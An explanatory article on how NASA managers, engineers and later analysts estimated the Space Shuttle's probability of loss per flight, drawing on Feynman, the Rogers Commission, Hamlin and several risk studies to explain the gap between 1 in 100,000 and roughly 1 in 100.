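# The Space Shuttle's failure probability: what NASA believed and what later analysis found

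## The Shuttle, its flight record and the meaning of a failure probability

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from April 1981 to July 2011. It carried crews of two to eight into low Earth orbit, usually with a satellite, a laboratory or a piece of the International Space Station in its cargo bay. Challenger broke up just after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard.

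People inside NASA held very different views of the chance of losing a Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that before the Challenger accident, managers put it near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), the NASA analyst Teri Hamlin used thirty years of experience to reassess the early flights and found a risk of about 1 in 10, ten thousand times the managers' estimate.

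### The vehicle, and why the crew could rarely escape

The orbiter, which most people call the Shuttle, was a winged craft about the size of a small airliner. It carried the crew and cargo, and glided back to a runway at the end of a mission. Its thin aluminium frame could not withstand the heat of re-entry, so it had a heat shield made of tiles and blankets over most of the surface and reinforced carbon panels on the nose and the front edges of the wings, where the air reached 2,800 to 3,000 °F (roughly 1,540 to 1,650 °C).

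Three main engines at the orbiter's tail burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen from the external tank, a foam-covered structure about 150 feet long. Two solid rocket boosters, attached to the sides of the tank, provided 85 percent of the thrust needed to reach orbit and fell away after about two minutes, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Each booster was a stack of segments that needed seals at the joints to hold in the burning gas. No earlier piloted spacecraft had used solid boosters. NASA chose them over liquid-fuelled ones largely because they cost less to develop.

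The crew was very unlikely to survive a booster failure. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman. Its *Other Safety Considerations* describes a vehicle that could survive the loss of one main engine at any point in the ascent. If two engines failed in the first five or six minutes, it would come down in the sea, and NASA's own safety panels thought the impact would probably kill everyone aboard. The Shuttle could not detect that a booster was about to fail, and it had no way to get the orbiter clear. The flight software included a fast separation that took about three seconds, but analysis showed that with the boosters still firing, the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently. Cutting the boosters' thrust first would have put such loads on the orbiter that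 it would have needed an estimated 19,600 pounds of extra structure, and NASA dropped that idea in 1973.

The first four flights carried two people each, in ejection seats. The seats were of little use during the ascent, because the crew would have ejected into the exhaust plumes. There was room for only a few seats, too few for later crews of five or more, and NASA removed them. From then until the Challenger accident, crews had no means of escape in the first two minutes of flight or in the final glide.

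The Shuttle's design had no escape system, so almost anything that destroyed the vehicle in flight would also kill the crew. NASA's analysts therefore usually count a single outcome, "loss of crew and vehicle". The design itself relied on an estimate of the risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board writes that NASA accepted the lack of an escape system because it believed that the Shuttle would be far safer than any other spacecraft.

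### 135 flights, two losses

The Shuttle's five orbiters made 135 flights. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2011) lists 39 for Discovery, 33 for Atlantis, 28 for Columbia, 25 for Endeavour and 10 for Challenger. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. Columbia broke up on the 113th, after another 87 safe flights, and the remaining 22 flights were safe.

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 67, or 1.5 percent, but that record is a fairly weak guide to the underlying risk. If every flight had carried the same risk, two losses would be consistent with any true rate between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19 (the usual 95 percent interval). The observed rate also varied widely over time, from 1 in 25 on the evening of 28 January 1986, after the loss of Challenger, to 1 in 112 on the day before Columbia's last re-entry. And the flights did not all carry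 the same risk, since NASA redesigned parts of the vehicle after each accident.

The Challenger accident began in a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joint had to spring outwards as ignition pressure opened a small gap between the segments. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and the air temperature at launch was 36 °F (2 °C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit below the coldest previous launch. *The Cause of the Accident*, the commission's chapter on the physical failure, describes puffs of smoke from the joint within the first seconds, a visible flame at about 58 seconds, and then a breach of the external tank. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch. The commission blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to temperature and several other conditions.

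Columbia's accident also started during launch, though nobody aboard knew it. About 81.7 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank, struck the front edge of the left wing and broke open the heat shield there. The 16-day mission continued with no apparent ill effect. On re-entry, hot air got in through the hole and melted the aluminium inside until the wing failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the crew could not have survived the break-up.

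A count of losses leaves out near misses, meaning flights that ended safely although something happened that could have destroyed the vehicle. The Shuttle had many of these, which Scott Johnson (2012) charts for NASA's Johnson Space Center in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*. In December 1983, leaking hydrazine fuel started a fire in the orbiter's rear compartment during the landing of flight STS-9. STS-27 returned with the most severe tile damage that NASA had seen up to then. Feynman argued that if the true probability of failure is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce troubles and near failures, which an analyst can use to help estimate the rate of loss.

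### What "1 in 100" can mean

Any particular flight either returns safely or does not, so a failure probability like 1 in 100 needs interpreting. People commonly interpret it in two ways, and much confusion about the Shuttle comes from switching between them.

On the first reading, the figure is a long-run frequency: the fraction of launches that would end in the loss of the vehicle if the same vehicle were launched many thousands of times. An appendix to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the report of a committee that reviewed NASA's risk methods after the Challenger accident, uses this thought experiment. Nobody can run the experiment, and its result depends on what stays fixed from one imagined launch to the next. A thousand launches on freezing mornings would not lose the same fraction of vehicles as a thousand launches spread over the Florida year.

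On the second reading, the figure is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone should expect a loss given what they know. Such a belief can be based on evidence. The same appendix separates "psychological" confidence, which is feeling good about one's own competence, from "engineering" confidence, which has to follow by fixed rules from test data, flight experience and calculation. The main rule is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

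The two readings fit together. The long-run frequency is an unknown quantity, and an analyst's knowledge about it takes the form of a curve spread over its possible values. With good information the curve is narrow. With poor information it is wide and may stretch across several powers of ten. To get one number for the next flight, the analyst takes the average of the possible frequencies, weighting each by how probable it is:

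P(loss on the next flight) = Σ P(frequency is *f*) × *f*

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the true frequency of losses is 1 in 100,000 flights, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 50. The probability of losing the next flight is then 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02, which is about 0.002, or 1 in 500. That is about two hundred times the management figure, even though the analyst thinks the management figure is probably right. An analyst can therefore give 1 in 100,000 as the chance of losing the next flight only if they are almost certain that the true frequency is not much higher.

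### Why the same flight can have two probabilities

Columbia flew the first mission in April 1981 and landed safely two days later. An analyst in 1981 and an analyst in 2011 could assign that flight quite different probabilities of loss, even though the vehicle was the same and neither made an arithmetic mistake, because in the second sense a probability depends on what the analyst knows as well as on the hardware.

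Hamlin's figure is a retrospective estimate, meaning the risk of a past flight recalculated with knowledge that was not available when it flew. It estimates how often a vehicle built and operated as the Shuttle was in 1981 would be lost, given what was learned from thirty years of flying about the ways it could fail. The calculation leaves out the fact that the first flight landed safely, because including it would make the risk zero. Analysts in 1981 were trying to estimate the same frequency with far less information.

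Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report Hamlin's results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 soon afterwards. They then recalculated the risk for the same vehicle without the information revealed by the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They found that just before Challenger's last flight, the retrospective risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at that time would have predicted.

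It would be unfair to fault the managers of 1985 simply because their estimate differs from the one made in 2011. They can fairly be judged on the evidence they had: the failure history of other rockets, the opinions of their own engineers, and the inspected hardware from 24 flights, some of it damaged. Even so, a factor of five is small compared with the gap between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, so not knowing about the two accidents explains only a little of that gap.

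### Two ways of getting a number

One way to estimate the risk of a new machine is to start with a base rate, the failure rate of comparable systems. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, launch vehicles in general fail between two and five percent of the time, whichever country builds them. The Shuttle's final failure rate of 1.5 percent is slightly below that range. Any base rate is open to dispute about which systems are comparable. A crewed vehicle gets more care than an uncrewed one, and it is debatable how much the extra care helps.

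The other way to estimate a failure probability is a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, which lists the ways a system can fail, gives each a probability and combines them into a total. The National Academies' appendix summarizes the method in three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The total leaves out any failure that nobody thought to list.

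### The three figures side by side

Multiplying a per-flight failure probability by the number of flights gives the expected number of losses, which can be checked against the flight record. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Over the 135 flights that took place, the engineers' figure comes closest to the two losses that occurred. The retrospective estimate gives far too many, but it describes only the early flights. Hamlin found that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the life of the programme, so the last entry in the table is the number of losses NASA could have expected if the early Shuttle had flown all 135 missions without improvement.

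| Probability of loss per flight | Who gave it | When | Expected losses in 135 flights at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management figure) | NASA management, according to Feynman | Before the Challenger accident; reported in 1986 | 0.00135 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers' figure) | Working engineers, according to Feynman | Before the Challenger accident; reported in 1986 | 1.35 |
| About 1 in 10 (retrospective estimate for the early flights) | Hamlin, NASA Johnson Space Center | 2011 | 13.5 |

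## How NASA management arrived at 1 in 100,000

NASA's chief engineer described the figure of 1 in 100,000 to Congress in March 1986 as a design objective, and NASA specialists gave it as their judgment when analysts asked how often a booster would fail. NASA had not calculated the figure. The agency had been wary of numerical risk estimates since the 1960s, when some early ones for the Moon programme came out alarmingly high.

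### The Apollo estimates

At the start of the Apollo Moon-landing programme, NASA accepted risk calculations as an aid to planning, but the results soon discouraged it, according to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001). *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) reports that one assessment gave Apollo a less than 5 percent chance of success. Another calculation implied that 30 astronauts would die before 3 came home safely. NASA's Administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm", and NASA stopped producing them.

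Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the error to the analysts' inputs. The analysts did not know how often each subsystem would fail, so to be safe they used high values instead of average ones. Such overestimates compound when a mission needs many subsystems to work. Suppose a flight depends on 100 subsystems, each of which actually fails once in 1,000 flights. The chance that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. If a cautious analyst enters a failure rate of 3 in 100 for each subsystem, the calculated chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

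Apollo then made six landings in seven attempts. If the chance of success had really been 5 percent, a record that good would have had a probability of about 1 in 10 million. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, and an explosion nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13, but nobody died in space. Jones thinks that fear of those odds, heightened by the fire, made people so careful that they beat the odds, and not that the pessimistic estimates were simply wrong.

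Many at NASA concluded more broadly that calculations of this kind were always too pessimistic. The former head of Apollo reliability and safety told an interviewer that statistics "don't count for anything" and that attention to design was what reduced risk. Apollo's 11 crewed flights without a death in space were too few to justify that conclusion. They discredited one estimate but did not show that the true risk was tiny, since they were compatible with a risk of death as high as about 1 in 4 per flight.

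There is better evidence that NASA gave up these calculations than there is about its reasons. Jones takes nearly all his quotations on the subject, including the Administrator's, from a single earlier account. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, gave Congress a plainer reason. *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported him as saying that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

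NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis instead of probabilities. Engineers go through the components one by one and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. If a failure could destroy the vehicle and they cannot design it out, they put the part on a Critical Items List. This is a good way to find weak points, but the list has no failure rates, so nobody can use it to calculate the risk of a flight or tell which listed part is the most dangerous.

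### The plutonium missions

NASA had to return to numerical risk estimates because it planned to launch two spacecraft from the Shuttle in May and June 1986, Galileo to Jupiter and Ulysses to study the Sun. Both got their electricity from generators heated by decaying plutonium, each holding about 9.2 kg of plutonium fuel, according to a staff paper of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The launches needed the President's approval, and the White House wanted to know the odds of a nuclear accident.

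Those odds depended heavily on how often the Shuttle would blow up. The Energy Department held that the casing around the plutonium would survive a pressure of 2,200 pounds per square inch. But a NASA safety analysis found that a Shuttle toppling over on the launch pad could produce as much as 19,600, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights* about a week after the Challenger accident. Officials could not rely on the casing alone, so in a draft environmental impact statement for Galileo, they argued that the risk of releasing plutonium should be small partly because the Shuttle's design was so reliable.

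The contractor J. H. Wiggins made the first of these risk studies. It identified the solid rocket boosters as the greatest danger and found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 in the historical data. Jones (2019) reports in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that NASA, which had commissioned the study, used what it called an engineering judgment to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. These rates were 25 and 250 times lower than the historical rate, and Air Force reviewers later objected that they had no quantitative justification.

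NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston then did its own analysis, dated 15 February 1985, which put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Over three steps, the assumed risk had fallen by a factor of 2,500 from the historical rate of 1 in 40 in the Wiggins study. None of the accounts of these studies mentions a test or design change that would explain the drop.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe several small, tightly restricted studies of Shuttle risk that outside analysts carried out before the Challenger accident. NASA required the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, alongside the limited record of past performance. Those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. The analysts combined that figure with their other inputs and estimated the failure probability of the whole vehicle at one in several thousand.

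This counts against Jones's main thesis, that the decision to drop risk analysis during Apollo was the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident. NASA did have risk analyses of the Shuttle before January 1986, but their results were reassuring because they were based on optimistic guesses. A risk analysis made in the 1970s from the same people's opinions might well have been just as reassuring.

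Only the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel refused to accept NASA's figure. The panel had members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, and gave the White House safety assessments of launches carrying nuclear material. It estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Colonel John Joyce, one of its chairmen, told Congress that the panel could not "stretch the historical data" as far as NASA's figure. NASA and the panel had still not agreed when Challenger was lost.

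### A booster, the engines or the whole Shuttle?

In the 1985 analysis, 1 in 100,000 was the probability that a booster would fail. People at NASA also used this number for other things.

*An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (Feynman, 1988) describes a meeting during the Challenger investigation at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the Shuttle's engines and boosters. Feynman asked three engineers and a manager, Mr. Lovingood, to write down the probability that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. Lovingood wrote that it could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident in the engines, minus "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a very small amount. Feynman asked how small, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

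Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. He said senior NASA officials told him the charges were unnecessary because the chance of failure for the Shuttle as a whole was 1 in 100,000.

| Probability of failure per flight | What could fail | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | A solid rocket booster | Johnson Space Center's 1985 analysis; NASA experts, as reported by Paté-Cornell and Dillon; Silveira, as a design objective |
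| 1 in 100,000 | The main engines | Lovingood, to Feynman |
| 1 in 100,000 | The whole vehicle | Senior NASA officials, according to Ullian |
| One in several thousand | The whole vehicle | Early risk analyses, as reported by Paté-Cornell and Dillon |

These numbers cannot all be right. If the boosters and the engines each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Shuttle, the risk from those two alone is 1 in 50,000, not counting the external tank, the heat shield or the landing.

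The problem gets much worse with more parts. In 1988, as NASA prepared to fly again, an opinion piece, the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, cited a report that the Shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts whose failure could each ruin a mission. If each fails independently once in 100,000 flights, the chance that at least one fails on a given flight is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹²³² ≈ 0.012

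or about 1.2 percent. That is close to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. To bring the risk for all 1,232 parts together down to 1 in 100,000, each would have to fail only about once in 123 million flights.

The calculation is only an illustration. Real parts do not share a single failure rate, and the opinion piece's figure included ruined missions that the crew would survive. The number of parts is also uncertain. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give 2,369 entries on the Critical Items List before the Challenger accident and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it, though the list also includes parts with a backup. If each of the 2,369 entries had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal failure, the total chance would be about 2.3 percent. Even so, a machine that depends on a thousand or more parts can have an ordinary failure rate when each part's rate is excellent.

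The gap between a manager's 1 in 100,000 and an engineer's 1 in 100 can't be fully explained by supposing that the manager meant one part and the engineer meant the whole Shuttle, because estimates also differed widely for the same part. At Marshall, Feynman asked everyone in the room the same question about the same engines, and the three engineers each answered about 1 in 200, which is 500 times Lovingood's figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA and the interagency panel also differed by a factor of 100 on the risk of the boosters.

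The evidence that NASA used 1 in 100,000 is strong for a booster but weaker for the whole vehicle. The booster figure appears in a dated analysis and in testimony to Congress. The evidence for the whole-vehicle figure is largely what Ullian told Feynman, although Paté-Cornell and Dillon also report that people at NASA casually quoted 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in a million for entire missions. The early formal analyses put the whole vehicle's failure probability at one in several thousand, far higher than the management figure but still tens of times lower than the engineers' 1 in 100.

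### The argument that crewed flight is different

NASA argued for setting aside the historical failure rates because they came from uncrewed rockets, and the Shuttle carried people. In the 1985 analysis, the Johnson Space Center wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was therefore "necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA takes more care with crewed rockets, which should make failures rarer. Silveira told Congress much the same, adding that the historical calculations ignored advances in rocket design and the larger safety margins of crewed vehicles.

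This argument has some merit, and Feynman accepted part of it. He thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate of a solid rocket below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reach even 1 in 1,000. NASA claimed 1 in 100,000, and nobody there seems to have explained how extra care could cut the failure rate by a factor of 2,500.

Feynman also objected to the word "necessarily". He could not tell whether the Johnson analysts meant that the probability of success was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they were stating a requirement for crewed rockets, which is not evidence that the Shuttle met it.

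He objected most sharply to the Johnson analysts' inconsistency. They refused to estimate the risk from the history of rockets, yet justified the refusal by saying that crewed programmes had "historically" achieved an extremely high degree of success. If they used past flights as evidence, they had to count the failures as well as the successes.

Counting only crewed flights would not have helped the analysts' case much. By the date of their analysis, the United States had flown 46 crewed space missions, 15 of them on the Shuttle, without losing anyone in flight. That record is compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 16 per flight. The 31 missions before the Shuttle also flew without solid rocket boosters, so they had almost no bearing on whether a booster would fail.

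The Johnson analysts said that crewed and uncrewed programmes differed in philosophy, with uncrewed programmes using numerical probabilities and crewed ones using engineering judgment. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was so far from the judgment of most of the engineers he had met.

### Reassurance or sincere belief

At the end of his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman offered two possible explanations for the management figure. NASA's managers may have been trying to secure funding by assuring the government that the agency was nearly perfect. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they were astonishingly out of touch with their own engineers.

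The case for the funding explanation starts with the Shuttle's support in Congress, which was much weaker than Apollo's. NASA sold the Shuttle as a cheap way to launch almost everything. Jones (2019) reports that James Fletcher, the Administrator who won approval for it, at first promised 60 flights a year. The Shuttle never came near that rate; by the time of the Challenger accident, it had made 25 flights in nearly five years. One of Fletcher's subordinates recalled a feeling that "if we said the wrong thing", the programme would be killed. NASA therefore had an obvious reason to hide alarming risk estimates, and by Jones's account it had already done so once, during Apollo.

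This evidence is circumstantial, however. People who exaggerate how often a spacecraft will fly and how little it will cost may exaggerate its safety too, but that doesn't show they did. The nearest thing to direct evidence is NASA's decision to replace 1 in 40 with 1 in 1,000 or better in the Wiggins study, but the people who made that change may have believed they were correcting a misleading statistic.

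After Apollo, many at NASA regarded standard failure data as too pessimistic for its carefully built hardware. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that failure probabilities did not fit well with how engineers usually think, which is in terms of safety factors. A part built to carry twice the expected load has a safety factor of two, but that number doesn't measure how often the part will break. Someone trained to think this way might take 1 in 100,000 to mean simply "very safe".

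The way officials responded when challenged also suggests that they believed the 1 in 100,000 figure. Lovingood at first avoided giving a number, but when Feynman pressed him in front of engineers who worked on the engines, he put the chance of success at 100 percent. Feynman writes that everyone's jaw dropped. If Lovingood had known that the chance of failure was nearer 1 in 200, he would surely have given an answer that was easier to defend in front of those engineers. Senior officials also told the commission that they had not known about the trouble with the booster seals, though Feynman had learned of it in his first briefing from engineers outside the agency's management. If they were telling the truth, they lacked the kind of information that would have made them doubt the figure.

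The two explanations can also work together. Bell and Esch's 1989 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *The Space Shuttle*, examined both political pressure and NASA's traditional engineering culture as influences on how the agency handled risk. In his 1988 article, Feynman suggested how one might contribute to the other. He thought managers who had oversold the Shuttle to Congress did not want to hear about its problems, because it is easier to make a promise honestly if nobody has told you that it can't be kept. He called this only a theory, and admitted that many people had explained to him why it was wrong but he had forgotten their reasons.

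A retired NASA official whom Jones quotes gave a similar account, saying that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" and put the risk at whatever level they thought acceptable, without checking it. This explanation fits the documents best. Silveira told Congress that NASA had set 1 in 100,000 as its objective for the boosters and had built them to meet it, which treats the target as if it were a result. Jones also quotes NASA's chief engineer as saying, even after the accident, that the actual risk "would be 10 to the minus 5", or 1 in 100,000, "based on engineering judgment".

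## How engineers and outside analysts arrived at about 1 in 100

The estimates near 1 in 100 came mostly from people who had counted failures, using the records of earlier rockets for the boosters and years of test-stand results for the main engines. The engineers' figure for the whole Shuttle is a round number that Feynman reported after the accident, and his evidence for it mainly concerns the boosters and main engines.

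### The record of earlier rockets

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer who disagreed with NASA about destruct charges, estimated the reliability of solid rockets from previous rocket flights. Feynman gives Ullian's count as 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or roughly 1 in 25. If the flights were a random sample, the true rate would lie between about 1 in 29 and 1 in 20. The larger uncertainty is whether those rockets were a good guide to the Shuttle's boosters.

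Feynman made two allowances in the boosters' favour. The count included the first few flights of new rockets, when engineers are still finding and fixing design errors, so he suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He then allowed for special care, which brought the rate somewhat below 1 in 100. Each allowance roughly halved the risk, and he gave no data for either.

These rates are for a single rocket, and the Shuttle had two, so Feynman doubled them. A rate of 1 in 100 per booster becomes about 1 in 50 per flight:

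1 − (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.0199

This assumes that the boosters fail independently. A cold morning or a bad batch of seals could affect both at once, and then the chance of losing the Shuttle would be somewhat less than double the risk from one booster, though never below it.

In a talk printed in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, Feynman (1987) said that Ullian himself put the danger at about 1 in 100 and thought that was high enough to justify the destruct charges. Feynman did not explain in the talk how Ullian got from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100, or say whether the figure already covered both boosters.

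Later work supports the allowance for early errors. Benjamin and colleagues found that the failure probability of a new launch vehicle typically halves over about its first 40 flights. The Shuttle, with only 24 flights before Challenger's last launch, was still in that early period, so giving its boosters the failure rate of a mature rocket was generous to NASA. Challenger's two boosters were the 49th and 50th to fly, and one of them failed. That happens to match the 1 in 50 figure exactly, but one failure in 50 is compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 9.

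Other counts of launch failures give higher rates. *Current Launch Vehicle Practice and Data Base Assessment* (Fragola and Booth, 1989), a study for the Air Force, put the historical reliability of launch vehicles against catastrophic failure at about 0.92, or one loss in every 12 or 13 launches. Propulsion failures dominated those losses. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. These counts cover whole vehicles, often with several stages, which should fail more often than a single solid rocket, but they support Feynman's doubt that anyone could build a booster that failed only once in 1,000 flights. Fragola and Booth write that the Air Force wanted 99 to 99.9 percent reliability from its future launchers, well above what existing ones achieved.

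### The Air Force review of 1983

Ullian's count became public only after the accident, but the Air Force had a similar estimate three years before it. In 1983 it sponsored a review of the Wiggins study, the first risk study for the plutonium missions. The reviewers, risk analysts Weatherwax and Colglazier, concluded that a booster would fail about once in every 35 Shuttle launches.

The review became news in February 1986. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, which drew on a Boston Globe story, attributed the report to the contractor Teledyne Energy Systems. The article said the estimate came from the documented failure rates of solid rockets in Air Force, Navy and NASA missile programmes. The report listed 14 failures that could destroy a Shuttle and ranked booster failure as the most likely.

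Weatherwax and Colglazier complained, in a passage Jones quotes, that the first study's contractor had collected failure data, disregarded it, and then assigned risk levels arbitrarily, "apparently per sponsor direction" (the sponsor was NASA). According to The Harvard Crimson, they added that the first study had clearly acknowledged that its more optimistic numbers had no quantitative basis. NASA could therefore have learned this from the first study, without the Air Force pointing it out.

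One failure in 35 launches, with two boosters on each, is about 1 in 70 per booster. That lies between Feynman's 1 in 50 for a mature rocket and his 1 in 100 for one built with special care. The agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because both estimates were based on the history of American rockets and probably included many of the same flights.

Accounts of the review also differ. Benjamin and colleagues give its result as 1 in 35, as the newspapers did, while Jones quotes a passage in which the boosters' track record suggests "around one-in-a-hundred". The Crimson described the estimate as about ten times NASA's official one. That would fit 1 in 100 compared with the first study's 1 in 1,000, so the review may have contained both 1 in 35 and 1 in 100. Even 1 in 100 is a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 that the Johnson Space Center adopted two years later.

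Edward Markey, the Massachusetts congressman who took up the report, exaggerated when he wrote to NASA that a catastrophic accident had been a virtual certainty if the report's estimates were right. At 1 in 35 per launch, the chance of at least one booster failure in 25 launches is about 52 percent. Over 100 launches, far fewer than NASA planned, it rises to about 94 percent.

The interagency safety panel also started from the historical record but settled on a much lower figure, 1 in 1,000, after three professional risk analysts studied 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches, the Los Angeles Times reported. A failure rate of 1 in 50 would have produced about 38 failures in that many launches, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 about two. Unless these rockets were far more reliable than the ones Ullian counted, the panel must have lowered its estimate substantially to allow for improved design.

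### The main engines

The Shuttle's main engines produced more thrust for their weight than any before them, so earlier engines were little guide to their risk. Feynman estimated it from the main engines' own running time.

He expected faults partly because of how NASA had developed the engines. Designers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and assemble a complete engine only when they understand most of the ways it can fail. NASA put the Shuttle's engine together all at once, with relatively little study of its components. To find out why a part had failed, engineers might have to risk a whole engine on the test stand, and a simple fix could force them to redesign the rest. The engine was supposed to last for 55 missions, but technicians had to replace one high-pressure pump every three or four missions and another every five or six.

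By early 1986 the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this was equivalent to 500 missions by a single engine. The average was 16 serious failures in 500 engine missions, or about 1 in 31.

That average would be unfair to the engine, because 13 of the failures came in the first 125,000 seconds and only three in the second. The rate had dropped from about 1 in 19 per engine per mission to about 1 in 83. Engineers had solved many of the early problems, but Feynman thought that some faults probably remained undiscovered and that some repairs might have missed the true cause. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds:

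1 surprise ÷ (250,000 seconds ÷ 500 seconds per mission) = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

He doesn't say why he chose one, but the trend supports it. If failures kept falling at the same pace, with each block of 125,000 seconds having 3/13 as many as the one before, the next two blocks would have about 0.7 and 0.16 failures, or nearly one in total. If the rate stopped improving, they would have six.

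A Shuttle has three engines, so if every failure from an undiscovered problem ruined the flight, the risk would be three times the 1 in 500 for a single engine, or about 1 in 167. Feynman allowed for failures that would stay confined to one engine and let the crew abort safely on the other two. He therefore used 1 in 500 for the whole mission and treated it as a minimum. This figure covered only undiscovered problems, so the risk from known but unsolved ones, such as cracks in the turbine blades, had to be added.

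The calculation is reliable only to about an order of magnitude. Its result depends on what counts as a serious failure, and a fault that wrecks an engine on a test stand might not destroy a Shuttle. Many tests also ran at 109 percent of the engine's rated power, while flights had used 104 percent. Engineers thought blades cracked about twice as fast at the higher setting, so the tests may have made the engines look somewhat worse than they were in flight.

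Feynman also collected other people's estimates of the risk from the engines.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability that the engines cause a failure, per flight | Multiple of management's figure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Feynman, for undiscovered problems only | At least 1 in 500 | 200 |
| Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 | About 330 |
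| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

The two lowest figures are hard to reconcile with the test record. At the failure rate seen in the second 125,000 seconds of testing, one of a Shuttle's three engines would fail seriously about once in 28 flights. Repairs and containment would have had to keep all but 1 in 360 of those failures from ruining a flight for Rocketdyne's 1 in 10,000 to be right, and all but 1 in 3,600 for management's figure to be right.

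No engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If each flight had carried a 2 in 100 chance of losing the vehicle to an engine failure, the probability of that record would have been only about 7 percent, so the consultant's upper figure was probably too high, at least for the engines as NASA later improved them. At 1 in 200, the probability is about 50 percent. The record therefore gives little reason to doubt the Marshall engineers' estimate, but it doesn't rule out the much lower estimates either.

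### The meeting at Marshall

Feynman learned that engineers had been writing alarmed memos about the booster seals, with no result. He wanted to find out whether communication was as poor in other parts of the programme, so he asked to talk to a couple of engine specialists at Marshall with no managers present.

The next morning managers came too, with a 123-page presentation that the staff had put together overnight. After two hours they had covered 20 pages. To save time, Feynman asked his main question, which was whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Lovingood, the manager, said they did not, since he had trained as an engineer. Feynman then asked everyone for a written estimate. The engineers estimated 1 in 200, and Lovingood estimated 1 in 100,000.

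Feynman had each person commit to an answer before hearing the others, so nobody could simply agree with the most senior person in the room. The managers' presence should, if anything, have made the engineers more cautious about giving an embarrassing figure. But everyone had just heard what Feynman suspected, and the Challenger accident was only weeks or months old, which may have influenced their answers. He also asked about the chance of a flight failing, which could include an abort that the crew survived.

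The three matching answers were also not independent, because the engineers worked on the same engine and knew the same test results. Feynman recalls that they wrote in technical terms such as "reliability limit", so they may have been repeating a number already familiar in their group. In his appendix to the commission's report, he gives the Marshall engineers' estimate as 1 in 300, without explaining the difference. Either figure is hundreds of times higher than Lovingood's.

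### Engineers who disagreed with engineers

Feynman's contrast between worried engineers and confident managers fits the Marshall meeting well, but not all of his evidence. The Rocketdyne engineers' estimate of the failure probability was 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers' and only 10 times higher than NASA management's. They knew the engine intimately, but their employer sold it. Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, defended a failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the boosters.

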